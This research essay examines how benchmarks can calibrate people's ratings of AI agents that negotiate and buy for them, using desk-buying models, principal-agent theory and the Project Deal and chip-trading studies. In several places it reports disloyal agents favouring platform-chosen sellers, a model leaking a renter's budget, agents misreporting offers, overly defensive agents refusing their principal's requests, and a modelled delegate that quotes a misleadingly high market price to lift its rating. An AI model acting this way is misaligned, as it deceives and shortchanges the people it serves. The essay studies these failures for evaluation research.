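# Counterfactual benchmarks for calibrating people's judgments of their AI delegates

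## What a satisfaction report says about an AI delegate

People have begun to let AI agents bargain and buy for them. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) names commercial services that already do this, including Pine AI, which handles phone disputes such as negotiating bills and cancelling subscriptions for its users. The firms that build these agents and the researchers who study them want to know whether the agents serve their users well, and the easiest way to find out is to ask the users. A *satisfaction report* is a person's own rating of a deal or of the agent, often a number from 1 to 7. But the person usually sees one result and has nothing to compare it with. A *counterfactual benchmark* is an estimate of what the same person would have obtained from another agent, another choice or the market under the same conditions.

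Suppose an AI agent pays $90 for a used desk that its user values at $100. The user is pleased and rates the agent 6 out of 7, not knowing that the seller would have accepted $60.

The buyer here is the *principal*, the person on whose behalf someone else acts, and the AI agent is the *delegate*. Each side has a *reservation price*, the worst price it would accept. The buyer's is $100 and the seller's is $60. Both sides gain from any price in between, so $60 to $100 is the *bargaining range*. A party's *surplus* is what it gains compared with having no deal. At $90, the buyer's surplus is $10 and the seller's is $30. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI negotiators, scores agreements by dividing the surplus the delegate obtains by the width of the bargaining range. For the desk, the score is 10/40, or a quarter of the available surplus.

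A reservation price depends on the buyer's alternatives as well as on what the buyer thinks the desk is worth. The negotiation primer in *PieArena* (2026), another test of AI negotiators, ties the walk-away point to a party's best alternative outside the negotiation. If a shop down the road sells the same desk for $80, walking away is worth $20 to the buyer, who should refuse any price above $80. The $90 deal is then worse than no deal, but a buyer who doesn't know about the shop will be just as pleased with it as if the shop didn't exist.

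The lowest price the seller would accept is $60, but no delegate could count on getting it, because the seller has good reason to hide it. A counterfactual benchmark is usually less demanding. If another delegate would have paid the same seller $75, then this one cost its principal $15, which is a fairer measure of the delegate than the full $30.

### Fidelity, skill and luck

The price a delegate negotiates depends on its fidelity, its skill and luck. *Fidelity* is how far the delegate pursues the principal's interests as the principal would on reflection. Skill is how well it bargains. Luck covers the rest, such as which seller turned up and what other offers that seller had.

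*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives an example of missing fidelity. A user asks a shopping agent for a phonograph under $500. The agent finds two sellers of the identical product and chooses the more expensive one. In one version, it does this because the platform that runs the agent has told it to favour certain sellers. The user still gets a phonograph within budget and has little reason to complain.

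More capable models are not automatically more faithful. *Loyal Agents* (2026) found that neither general capability nor existing alignment training was enough to ensure loyalty. In its tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 revealed a user's budget and lease constraints while negotiating a rental. Fidelity and skill are hard to separate in a case like this. A delegate that reveals the budget may give the renter's interests too little weight, or it may fail to foresee how a landlord will use the number, and the rent is the same either way.

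One way to address this problem is to assess the delegate's conduct as well as the price it negotiates. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) takes five duties from the law of agency (loyalty, obedience, confidentiality, candor and diligence), uses the negotiation log to check whether the delegate met each one, and reports surplus separately. It counts misreporting an offer to the principal as a breach, which bears directly on satisfaction because the principal often has only the delegate's account to go on when rating the deal. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* warns of the opposite failure, in which delegates are so defensive that they turn down their own principal's cooperative requests.

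A faithful and skilful delegate can also get a bad price. Suppose it can make only one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and knows that four in five sellers of such desks hold out for $90 while the fifth would take $60. Offering $60 wins a surplus of $40 one time in five, or $8 on average, while offering $90 wins $10 every time, so the delegate should offer $90. If the seller would have taken $60, the principal pays $30 more than necessary. Bad luck doesn't explain the overpayment either, because buyers hope to meet sellers who will accept less. *TERMS-Bench* makes the general point that a shortfall alone does not show whether a delegate misread the other side, faced uncertainty it could not remove, or understood the situation and failed to act on it. Averaging over many deals reduces the effect of luck but does not separate fidelity from skill.

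The principal's own instructions can also lead to a poor result without the delegate being at fault. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an office marketplace in which AI delegates did all the trading, one participant wanted to come across as nice and "not a haggler". A delegate that pays $90 on behalf of such a person may have done what it was asked to do.

### What people rate when they rate a deal

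To judge how much of the buyer's 6 is about the $90, it is best to start with evidence about people who negotiated for themselves. In *What do people value when they negotiate?*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu (2006) asked 103 students, community members and professional negotiators to recall two recent negotiations and list everything that had mattered to them. Half of them listed nothing about the objective terms of the agreement, such as its price or the quality of the goods. Those who did list such terms rated them no more important than the other things they listed. Fifteen negotiation experts then sorted typical answers into piles, which fell into four groups. The researchers used these groups to build a 16-question survey, the Subjective Value Inventory, with four questions per group. People answer each question on a scale from 1 to 7.

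| Feelings about | Sample question | Correlation with points won |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome | "How satisfied are you with your own outcome …?" | 0.25 |
| The self | "Did you behave according to your own principles and values?" | −0.06 |
| The process | "Do you feel your counterpart(s) listened to your concerns?" | 0.16 |
| The relationship | "Did the negotiation make you trust your counterpart(s)?" | 0.05 |

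The last column comes from a class exercise in which 104 business students negotiated a sale of recycling equipment, with a points score for every possible agreement. Only the correlation between points and satisfaction with the outcome was statistically distinguishable from zero. It was small, at 0.25, which means points account for about 6% of the variation in how people felt about their outcome. These students took part in the whole negotiation, so a principal who knows much less, having received only a one-line message from a delegate, would presumably judge the outcome no better.

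Expectations seem to explain much of the remaining variation in satisfaction. The same students rated how the result compared with what they had expected, and that rating correlated at 0.76 with their feelings about the outcome. Some of this correlation may arise because each student filled in both questionnaires at one sitting. Still, it fits an older theory by Oliver, Balakrishnan and Barry that satisfaction with a settlement is a judgment of whether it was better or worse than expected. On this theory, a price of $90 pleases a buyer who expected $95 and annoys one who had hoped for $70. Curhan and colleagues also cite experiments in which negotiators with higher aspirations got better deals but were less happy with them.

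People may lean on expectations because their own feeling of success is often the only feedback they have. Outside a classroom, a negotiator rarely learns the best deal the other side would have accepted, or what peers would have got in an identical situation.

The inventory needs some adapting for the principal of an AI delegate, who may never meet the counterpart. The question about being listened to then has no clear object, unless the delegate is the one who should have listened. *KODIS* (2025), a collection of dispute dialogues, uses a shorter, eight-question version with plain items such as "Did I get a good deal?" and "Did I lose face?". But two AI studies that used the inventory asked someone other than the principal. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, put the 16 questions to the AI negotiators after simulated price talks.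 Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, used it to measure the impression an AI negotiator left on the other side.

### Why a gap is not automatically an error

Some of what the score measures besides money matters to the principal, so it can't all be treated as noise. People want decent treatment, a clear conscience and the ability to deal with the other side again. In the class exercise, students later said which of their past counterparts they wanted as a teammate in a task that counted towards their grade. Their subjective value predicted these choices (a standardised coefficient of 0.42), but their points did not (0.05). A later year-long study of job negotiators examined how well such feelings last.

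Money and goodwill can also conflict when AI systems negotiate. Vaccaro and colleagues ran about 120,000 negotiations between AI agents using instructions written by 253 people. Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals and left their counterparts with higher subjective value, but they claimed less for themselves in the deals they reached. A tenant with a warm delegate might pay somewhat more rent but start out on good terms with the landlord, and it is up to the tenant to decide whether that is a good trade.

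People will also accept smaller gains to keep control. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade chips in groups of three for a cash bonus that depended on their gains. Each person played one game with an AI advisor that recommended moves, one with a coach that commented on the player's own plans, and one with a delegate that acted without asking. All three used the same model. When asked which they would want next time, 44% chose the advisor and 19% chose the delegate. Yet only access to the delegate was associated with a rise in the group's total surplus, and that advantage is tentative (p = 0.033, or 0.10 after correction for multiple comparisons).

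Many who preferred the advisor wrote that they liked staying in control, which is a legitimate preference that a benchmark based only on money would miss. But the researchers had deliberately not told participants how well the AI played, so some of the 44% may have chosen the advisor because they underrated the delegate. The preference question does not distinguish them from people who would have knowingly given up the money.

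It matters why the buyer was satisfied. If the buyer hears about the $60 and doesn't mind, having wanted a desk by Friday with no fuss, the 6 was a fair report. But the 6 rested on a false belief if the buyer was pleased only because $90 looked like the result of hard bargaining.

### Discrimination and calibration

A company choosing between delegates needs satisfaction scores with *discrimination*, meaning that they rank better-performing delegates above worse ones. Say delegate A pays $75 on average for desks like this one, delegate B pays $90, and a coin toss decides which one each buyer gets. The scores discriminate if A's buyers give an average of 6.1 and B's give 5.2, but not if both groups average 5.8. Project Deal came close to the second pattern, since the people with the weaker agent got worse prices but did not notice.

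Satisfaction scores are *calibrated* if the same score corresponds to the same real performance across people and delegates. One buyer might give a 6 when the delegate captures half of the bargaining range, while a more easygoing buyer gives a 6 for a tenth of it. Even if each buyer ranks their own deals perfectly, their scores aren't comparable, so a delegate with easygoing customers will look better than an equally good one with demanding customers.

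Even scores with both properties would not show whether a delegate was loyal. If the scores tracked surplus exactly, a disloyal expert and a loyal amateur who paid the same price would get the same rating.

To find out how good the scores are, a researcher needs some reference point besides the principal's expectation, and there are five main places to look:

- **Other delegates:** a second delegate does the same job under the same conditions, and the researcher compares the two results or shows both to the principal.
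- **Computed bargaining ranges:** in a simulated negotiation the designers set both reservation prices and can work out how much there was to win, and with a measure of this general kind Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* found that AI agents usually complete the task but often accept poor deals.
- **Market data:** prices that other people paid for comparable goods at about the same time stand in for what the principal could have had.
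- **Disclosure:** the researcher tells the principal the hidden facts, such as the seller's $60, and asks for the rating again.
- **Later consequences:** the researcher waits to see how the deal turns out, and whether the principal comes to regret it.

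## Theory: when a benchmark adds information

A benchmark can make a judgment of the delegate more accurate, but a badly chosen one makes it less accurate than looking at the result alone. Whether a benchmark helps depends mostly on how much of the result comes from circumstances that the delegate and the benchmark share, and a small model shows how.

### A model with numbers

Suppose a delegate buys desks like the one above, and call the buyer's surplus in dollars the outcome. It has three parts:

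outcome = market conditions + delegate's contribution + noise

Market conditions are whatever any delegate would have faced on that occasion, such as which seller turned up and how many other buyers were around. The contribution is what this delegate adds to, or loses from, the result an average delegate would get. It combines skill and fidelity. Noise is luck peculiar to the one negotiation. A benchmark, such as the price a second delegate got from the same seller, shares the market conditions but has an error of its own:

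benchmark = market conditions + benchmark noise

Assume that the four quantities are independent, with standard deviations of $30 for market conditions and $5 each for the contribution, the noise and the benchmark noise. These figures are illustrative, but second-hand markets do vary much more than competent buyers do.

Variances of independent quantities add, so the outcome has a variance of 900 + 25 + 25 = 950 and a standard deviation of about $30.80. Its correlation with the contribution is 5/30.8, or about 0.16. A ranking of delegates based on one deal each would therefore mostly reflect the sellers each delegate happened to meet.

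Subtracting the benchmark cancels the market conditions, leaving the contribution and two noise terms, which together have a variance of 75 and a standard deviation of about $8.70. The correlation rises to 5/8.7, or about 0.58.

Repeated deals by the same delegate also help, because the delegate's contribution stays the same while everything else averages out. Over ten independent deals, the variance of the average outcome is 25 + 925/10 = 117.5 and the correlation is about 0.46. With a benchmark for each deal, the variance is 25 + 50/10 = 30 and the correlation is about 0.91. It would take 19 deals without a benchmark to learn as much as from one deal with it.

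Those ten deals have to be independent, though. If the delegate made all of them in the same bad week, under the same market conditions, the average outcome would still correlate only 0.16 with the contribution, while the correlation for the benchmarked outcome would stay at 0.91. Benchmarks are therefore most useful when the same bad luck affects many deals.

### When subtracting only adds noise

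Subtracting the benchmark removes the variance of the market conditions but adds the variance of the benchmark noise. This helps if it adds less variance than it removes, which here means benchmark noise below $30, and hurts otherwise.

A researcher doesn't have to subtract the whole benchmark. The best fraction to subtract is

market variance / (market variance + benchmark noise variance)

which is also the slope from a regression of outcomes on the benchmark, so a researcher can estimate it from past deals. The table gives the correlation with the delegate's contribution for a single deal.

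| Market SD | Benchmark noise SD | Outcome alone | Minus whole benchmark | Minus best fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $5 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.58 (fraction 0.97) |
| $30 | $40 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.20 (fraction 0.36) |
| $3 | $5 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.66 (fraction 0.26) |

The benchmark in the second row is poor, perhaps an average of asking prices for desks of every age and size. In the third row, the market hardly moves, so there is little to remove. Subtracting the whole benchmark makes things worse in both rows, but subtracting the right fraction still helps a little.

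### The informativeness principle

Economists reached a general version of this result while studying pay. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, considered a principal who hires a risk-averse agent and sees the payoff but not the agent's effort. Call the payoff x, the agent's action a, and some additional signal y. The signal is uninformative if the joint density of x and y can be written as

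f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a)

for almost every x and y. The action then appears only alongside x, so x carries everything the pair can reveal about the action (in statistical terms, x is a *sufficient statistic*). If the density does not factor in this way, y is informative.

The theorem starts from the best contract that depends only on x. It assumes that the agent has a single best action under that contract, and that this action is not at the limit of what the agent can do. Then some contract that also uses y makes both parties strictly better off if and only if y is informative, meaning that it adds information about what the agent did beyond what the result x already shows.

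A benchmark passes this test even though the delegate has no influence on it. Suppose an outcome is $35 better than average. On that evidence alone, the best estimate of the delegate's contribution is about +$0.90, since most of the $35 probably came from a good market. If the benchmark is also $40 better than average, the estimate falls to about −$1.30, because the market was very good and the delegate seems to have made slightly less of it than it should have.

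In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) distinguishes two kinds of informative signal. Some give direct information about what the agent did, while others give information about outside conditions that helps to interpret the result. A negotiation log, like the one *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* uses to check a delegate's duties, gives direct information about the delegate's actions, whereas a market benchmark gives information only about outside conditions. In the 1979 paper's example of the second kind, a repairman's pay depends on how long a machine keeps running. If the owner can find out which component failed, the best contract pays more when the failure was in a part outside the repairman's control.

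Holmström also showed that any informative signal, however noisy, has positive value if it costs nothing to obtain and use. He added that this may not hold if the principal considers only a limited class of contracts, such as linear ones. Subtracting the benchmark dollar for dollar is an even narrower rule, which is why it did harm in the second row of the table even though the noisy benchmark there was informative.

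The theorem about contracts is relevant to AI delegates, even though nobody pays them a wage, because the best contract rewards results in proportion to how strongly they indicate effort. Holmström finds this surprising, because in the model the principal can already predict what the agent will do and has nothing to infer. Someone evaluating an AI delegate does have to infer its effort from its results, so the statistical part of the theory applies more directly here than to pay.

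### Comparing delegates with one another

*Relative performance evaluation* means judging an agent partly by how others did. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1982) derives it from the same principle and concludes that "competition per se is worthless" and that competition between agents has merit only as a way to extract information.

The formal result concerns agents whose outputs share a common shock, such as a regional recession. Other agents' results are useful because they show what conditions were like. As Green and Stokey (1983) summarise the result in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, the shock may be added to each agent's output or may multiply it. The group's average output is a sufficient statistic for the information about the shock, so the best contract for each agent needs only that agent's output and the average. *Common Shocks and Relative Compensation Schemes*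 notes that this depends on specific assumptions about production and on normally distributed shocks.

In the desk model, a second delegate's own contribution and luck both add noise to the benchmark. With a standard deviation of $5 each, they lower the correlation for one deal to 0.50. Averaging the results of ten other delegates, all dealing with the same seller under the same conditions, would raise it to 0.67. Even a perfect benchmark couldn't raise it above 0.71, because the luck in the delegate's own negotiation would remain. A researcher can have ten delegates approach the same seller in a simulation by resetting the seller each time, but this is hardly possible in a real market.

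Green and Stokey studied *tournaments*, in which pay depends only on rank, as it would on a leaderboard of delegates. They describe each competitor as being judged against a random standard, the opponent's output. When the agents share no common shock, the best individual contracts beat the best tournament, because the comparison only adds noise. When the common shock is large enough, the best tournament does better. With enough agents, it does as well as if the principal could observe the shock directly.

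The best scheme also depends on the sign of the correlation between agents' performances. *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?* (Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux, 2024), a survey of this literature, shows with a two-agent model that the best scheme compares agents when the correlation is positive, judges each alone when it is zero, and rewards them for doing well together when it is negative. Negative correlation is quite possible among shopping agents. If two delegates are after desks in a town with one generous seller, the first to arrive leaves the other with worse options. The first delegate's good price then helps excuse the second's worse one, and subtracting it would punish the second delegate twice.

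A benchmark can also remove some of what the researcher wants to measure. Yildirim (2024), in *Collective vs. Relative Performance Evaluation with Career Concerns*, gives the example of a manager with two new employees whose abilities are unknown but identical. If the manager promises to tell future employers only the difference between their results, neither employee has a reason to work hard, because the difference cancels out the ability they wanted to demonstrate.

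Two delegates built on the same AI model could be in much the same position. In the desk model, if their contributions correlate at 0.8, the difference between their results correlates at only 0.13 with either one's contribution, below the 0.16 obtained without a benchmark. The difference still shows which delegate is better, but it gives almost no information about whether both are bad.

The benchmark should hold fixed only what the delegate could not choose, and this applies to timing too. Holmström warns in his lecture that fully removing the effect of oil prices from oil executives' pay would distort their investment decisions. Similarly, if a delegate may choose when to buy, choosing a good week is part of its job. If the benchmark used prices in the week of purchase, a delegate that bought at the peak would look no worse than one that waited for a lower price.

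Comparison also gives people reasons to tamper with the comparison group. Gibbons and Murphy (1989), in *Relative Performance Evaluation for Chief Executive Officers*, list sabotaging co-workers, colluding with them to shirk, and applying for jobs with inept co-workers. Similarly, a company that picks the benchmark for its own delegate has a reason to pick a weak one. Gibbons and Murphy nevertheless found that firms do judge chief executives relative to the industry and the market. Pay revisions and the chance of keeping the job rose with the firm's performance and fell with that of the industry and the market, other things being equal.

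### Different benchmarks answer different questions

So far the contribution has been a single number, but a principal may want to know whether the delegate was disloyal, whether it was incompetent, or just whether it was worth using. Each question needs a different benchmark. Suppose a researcher could rerun the purchase of the desk at $90 from the same seller in three other ways.

| Who buys | Price | Gap from $90 | What the gap measures |
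|---|---|---|---|
| A stronger delegate | $75 | $15 worse | Skill and fidelity together |
| The same delegate, with no reason to favour the seller | $82 | $8 worse | Fidelity |
| The principal, without a delegate | $95 | $5 better | Whether delegating paid |

The $15 gap alone doesn't show what went wrong. Rerunning the same delegate holds skill constant, so the $8 comes from its divided loyalty. If the stronger delegate was entirely faithful, the remaining $7 comes from the difference in skill.

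The principal still came out $5 ahead by delegating and saved the time of haggling. A disloyal delegate can therefore be well worth using, and a principal who compares it only with acting alone will be content with it. Before giving it up, the principal would want to know whether a more loyal delegate was available.

The comparison that holds skill constant is the hardest of these to arrange with people. Economists have come closest by comparing how real estate brokers sell their own homes with how they sell their clients' homes. With AI, arranging this comparison can be as easy as changing an instruction. In the phonograph example from *AI Agents and the Law*, a researcher could run the agent with and without the platform's instruction to favour certain sellers, and compare the prices.

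This comparison isolates fidelity only if nothing else changes between the runs. A delegate buying for itself may care only about price, while its principal also wanted to be pleasant to the seller. A rerun also can reveal only disloyalty that comes from the incentive the researcher removed. If a model's training left it careless with its user's secrets, as GPT-5.5 was with the renter's budget, it will be equally careless in both runs and the gap will be zero.

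### A model of the rating

A principal's satisfaction is already a kind of benchmarked measure, because people judge a result against what they expected. A simple model is

rating = baseline + slope × (outcome − reference point) + noise

where the reference point is the principal's own expectation. If that expectation followed market conditions with an error of only $5, and the rating had no other noise, ratings would correlate 0.58 with the delegate's contribution, just like the benchmarked outcomes. If the principal expects the same surplus whatever the market is doing, the figure is 0.16. A strong link between satisfaction and expectations, like the one Curhan and colleagues found, is thus harmless in itself. It becomes a problem when principals know too little to form good expectations.

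The problem is bigger when the buyer's expectation comes from the delegate. Suppose the buyer gives a 4 when the price is as expected, adds a point for every $5 below that, and subtracts a point for every $5 above it. One delegate reports that sellers are asking $100 this week, then buys at $90 and gets a 6. Another truthfully says that $80 looks achievable, then pays $82 and gets only a 3.6, even though the buyer spent $8 less.

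In this model, lowering the principal's expectation by $5 raises the rating as much as getting $5 off the price, and is usually much easier. If a developer selects or trains delegates on such ratings, they will be pushed towards pessimistic forecasts, even if no one intends it.

More data does not solve this. Suppose delegates habitually lower their principals' expectations by different amounts, with a standard deviation of $10 unrelated to their contribution, and that those expectations otherwise follow the market to within $5. Ratings from one deal then correlate 0.38 with the contribution. Averaging ten deals raises the correlation to only 0.44, because the habit is as stable as the contribution and doesn't average out. If no delegate lowered expectations, the ten-deal correlation would be 0.91.

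A delegate that warns its principal about a bad market may be right. An accurate warning brings the principal's expectation closer to real conditions, which makes the rating more informative, and it is part of the candor a delegate owes its principal. To tell such warnings from manipulation, a researcher can record the delegate's forecasts and check them against benchmarks over many deals. Asking principals what they expect before the delegate has told them anything also helps.

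### Correcting for how people use the scale

Scores are poorly calibrated when the baseline and the slope in the rating model vary from person to person. If delegates are randomly assigned to buyers, these differences average out over enough buyers and the comparison between delegates is fair. The differences remain a problem when buyers choose their own delegates, or when a researcher wants to know what a score of 6 means.

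King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, developed a correction for this called *anchoring vignettes*. Their main example was political efficacy, meaning how much influence people have over their government. The method has three steps:

1. Respondents rate themselves. They answered how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, on five levels from "No say at all" to "Unlimited say".
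2. They rate several imaginary people on the same scale, in random order. All of these people lack clean drinking water. At one end, Alison and her neighbours back an opposition candidate who seems set to win. At the other, Moses cannot vote, thinks nobody in government cares, and suffers in silence.
3. The researcher replaces each self-rating with its position among that person's own vignette ratings. With three vignettes, the new score runs from 1 (below the lowest vignette) through 2 (equal to it) and 3 (between the lowest and the middle one) up to 7 (above the highest).

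Everyone reads about the same Moses, so if two people rate him differently, they must be using the scale differently. The correction for this can be large. In surveys of 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico, the Chinese respondents reported more say in government than the Mexicans, who had recently voted their ruling party out of office. Correcting the ratings with the vignettes reversed the order. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say in government below Moses's.

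If ratings are continuous and free of error, two vignettes are enough to recover a comparable score. Suppose each person's ratings are a baseline plus a slope times the true level, and fix the lower vignette at 0 and the higher at 1. The lower vignette's rating z₁ is then the baseline, and the difference z₂ − z₁ is the slope. A self-rating y therefore corresponds to a true level of

(y − z₁) / (z₂ − z₁)

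The same arithmetic would work for ratings of deals. A demanding buyer might rate their own deal 4, a poor deal in a vignette 2 and a good one 5. Their corrected score is (4 − 2)/(5 − 2), or 0.67. An easygoing buyer might rate their own deal 6 and the same vignettes 5 and 7, for a corrected score of (6 − 5)/(7 − 5), or 0.5. The demanding buyer was therefore more satisfied, despite giving their own deal a lower rating.

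The method rests on two assumptions. *Response consistency* means people use the scale the same way for themselves as for the people in the vignettes. In King and colleagues' example, it fails if respondents who feel inferior to the people in the vignettes set a higher bar for saying they themselves have "a lot of say". *Vignette equivalence* means everyone understands each vignette as showing the same level of the same thing, apart from random error. It fails if some readers think a vignette is about influence through elections while others think it is about personal connections.

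Vignettes also create practical problems. When people give two vignettes the same rating, or put them in an unexpected order, the researcher gets a range of possible scores instead of one. Asking everyone about every vignette also makes the survey long, but King and colleagues offer a statistical model that needs vignette answers from only a sample of respondents. *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* (King and Wand, 2007) later added methods for evaluating and choosing vignettes.

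Both assumptions are especially likely to fail with AI delegates. Vignette equivalence requires people to judge deals on a single dimension, but they judge them on money, fair treatment and relationships. Someone who doesn't want to seem like a haggler may think a vignette about a hard-won discount describes a bad deal.

Response consistency is at risk because principals know so little about their own deals. A vignette might describe a buyer whose agent paid $90 to a seller who would have taken $60. Principals who read it would know the seller's limit when judging that deal, but not when judging their own $90 desk. If the researcher leaves the limit out, readers see only what a real principal would see, and the corrected scores are comparable measures of how pleased people are. But a buyer who wrongly believes that $90 was a bargain will still get a high score.

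## Experiments that show principals what another delegate achieved

A second delegate's result gives a principal the most direct reference point for judging their own delegate. This comparison is rarely possible with human brokers, because nobody can sell the same house twice. AI delegates can bargain over the same goods as many times as a researcher likes, as long as only one set of deals counts.

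### Project Deal

Anthropic did this with real people and goods in Project Deal. In December 2025, 69 employees in its San Francisco office volunteered to let AI agents trade their belongings, and each received a $100 budget. Anthropic's model Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The agents then listed the goods on Slack and haggled with one another, and nobody could step in or approve a deal.

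Anthropic ran this market four times in parallel, with the same people, goods and instructions. In Runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model at the time. In Runs B and C, each person's agent had a 50% chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Only Run A was real, but participants did not learn this until they had seen their results from all four runs and answered a survey about them. They also did not know how the runs differed.

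| Measure | Difference with Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price as seller, same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price as buyer, same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | 0.217 points higher | 0.378 |
| Fairness of a deal (1 to 7, 4 is fair) | 4.05 with Opus, 4.06 with Haiku | not given |
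| Ranking of own results | 17 put Opus higher, 11 put Haiku higher | 0.345 |

The price differences are sizeable relative to the median sale price of $12. In one case, the same person sold the same broken folding bike to the same colleague for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Anthropic warns that the price effects may be overstated, because Opus agents may have found better opportunities as well as bargaining harder.

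The choice of model mattered more than the instructions. People who told their agents to bargain aggressively sold their goods for about $6 more, but mainly because they had asked for higher prices to begin with. Once Anthropic controlled for this, the effect was about $1 and not statistically significant. Buyers who gave their agents aggressive instructions did not pay significantly less either.

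### Did people miss the difference?

Anthropic concluded that people with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage. A headline in The Decoder, a technology news site, made the stronger claim that "the losers don't even notice". That may be true, but the survey was too small to establish it.

The ranking result comes from the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. If people ranked their results at random, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 11 would occur about a third of the time. But with 28 people, a sign test reaches p < 0.05 only if at least 20 are on one side. If the true share of people who would prefer their Opus result were 17 in 28, or 61%, the test would detect this only about one time in six. Anthropic would have needed about 170 such people to detect it four times in five.

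The 95% confidence interval for the share runs from about 41% to 78%, so the data are consistent both with people being unable to tell the results apart and with three in four preferring what Opus got them.

The satisfaction result is similarly imprecise. A difference of 0.217 points with a p-value of 0.378 implies a standard error of about 0.25 and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.27 to 0.70. The imaginary desk buyer in the rating model, who adds a point for every $5 saved, would rate a deal half a point higher if the price were $2.50 lower. Half a point is within that interval, so Project Deal's results don't rule out that its participants were just as sensitive to price.

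Anthropic estimated the price effects from 782 transactions, comparing each item with itself. Its evidence on satisfaction comes from a much smaller sample of 61 people who started a survey, 52 of whom finished it. These differences could explain why the price effects were statistically significant and the satisfaction effect was not, so the contrast alone does not show that people were insensitive to price.

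Even people who noticed every difference between the runs would not all have ranked Opus first, because some must have done better with Haiku. People got different goods as well as different prices in each run. In Run A, where one participant had Opus, the stronger model, his agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Luck also played a part, because the software called on the agents in random order.

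Anthropic could estimate how many of the 28 participants did better with Opus than with Haiku. In the interviews, participants said how much they wanted for their goods and how much they would pay for the things they wanted, so a researcher could roughly calculate each person's surplus in each run. If only 18 had a larger surplus with Opus, then 17 preferring its result would not suggest that participants couldn't tell which model had done better for them. Checking whether the 11 who preferred Haiku's result were the ones who did better with Haiku would be even more informative.

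Runs A and D could also help, since every agent used Opus in both. Any difference between a person's results in these two runs comes from luck, and any difference between their ratings comes from luck and inconsistent rating. These differences would give a baseline for judging the differences between Opus and Haiku.

The almost identical fairness scores are hard to interpret because ratings in opposite directions may have cancelled out. The scale ran from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Suppose 1 meant unfair to the buyer and 7 unfair to the seller. A Haiku agent that overpays might then get a 3, and one that sells too cheaply might get a 5, for an average of 4. The same cancellation would give Opus agents an average of 4, however lopsided their deals were. The problem would not arise if the two ends meant "unfair to me" and "unfair to the other person". Analyzing Haiku's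 purchases and sales separately would avoid it in either case.

A larger survey with the same design still wouldn't show how people rate a deal when they have nothing to compare it with, because everyone saw all four results before rating any of them. People with an AI delegate usually have no such comparison. A better design would have half the participants rate a single result first, then see the others and rate it again. The first ratings would show whether satisfaction differs between delegates when people have no benchmark, and the change in ratings would show what the benchmark adds.

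It would also help to ask participants a question such as "In which run did your agent get you better prices?" The answers would distinguish people who missed the difference from those who noticed it but were equally happy with both agents. Someone can easily feel that way, especially when the amounts are small and the buyers are colleagues.

### What people choose after trying each kind of help

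Participants in Project Deal looked at results that agents had produced without them. In Zhu and colleagues' *Choose Your Agent*, participants used the AI themselves in chip-trading games, trying the advisor, the coach and the delegate in random order.

Each player started a game with ten chips of each colour. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player had private values for the other colours. On each turn one player proposed a swap, and the other two decided privately whether to accept. The researchers knew everyone's values, so they could calculate the largest total surplus available to a group and express the surplus it achieved as a share of that maximum.

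Groups without AI, from an earlier study with the same rules and payments, averaged 0.537. The tentative gain from access to the delegate was 0.084. The gains from the coach (0.026) and the advisor (0.006) were not statistically distinguishable from zero. Yet more than twice as many players wanted the advisor next time as wanted the delegate. Another 15% chose the coach, and 21% wanted no AI help.

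Zhu and colleagues think the delegate did better because players could not interfere with it. When players asked the advisor for a proposal, they changed it 29% of the time, more often to make the trade smaller than to make it larger. Only 31% revised their own proposal after hearing from the coach, and when deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, they stuck to their first answer 96% of the time. Time pressure may also have contributed, because the AI took more than ten seconds of a 60-second turn to respond, which left players less time to consider its advice, whereas the delegate acted without waiting for them.

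Players had little evidence to help them recognise the best option. Nobody had told them how well the AI played, and their own results were weak evidence because group scores varied from game to game, with a standard deviation of about 0.21. Even if the estimated effects are exactly right, a group would do better in its delegate game than in its advisor game only about 60% of the time. Many players who cared only about money would therefore have preferred the advisor after playing.

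Zhu and colleagues suggest that interfaces could show people counterfactual outcomes to help them decide how much to rely on an AI. A researcher could test this by telling a random half of players what each kind of help had earned in past games before asking which they want. If these players chose the delegate much more often than the others did, then the advisor's popularity was partly due to people not knowing what each kind of help earned.

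### When delegates affect one another's results

Comparing two delegates is simplest when each principal's result depends only on their own delegate. Statisticians call this condition the *stable unit treatment value assumption*. The assumption fails when people trade with one another, because changing one person's delegate also changes what everyone else can get. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this problem, called *interference*, affects their estimates.

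The study's figures show that comparing players only within the delegate games can be misleading. Players in these games who never used the delegate to make a proposal had an average individual score of 0.218, which was 21.6% higher than the 0.179 average in games without AI. Players who did use it averaged 0.201. A researcher who compared only these two groups would conclude that using the delegate lowered players' scores by 0.017, even though both groups scored higher than players in games without AI.

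One possible explanation is that delegates made good offers, which their unassisted opponents could accept. The evidence for this spillover is weak (p = 0.054, or 0.16 after correction). Zhu and colleagues suspect that the apparent spillover partly reflects strong players choosing to play by hand. They point out that unassisted players gained nothing in the advisor games, which had about as many accepted AI-assisted trades.

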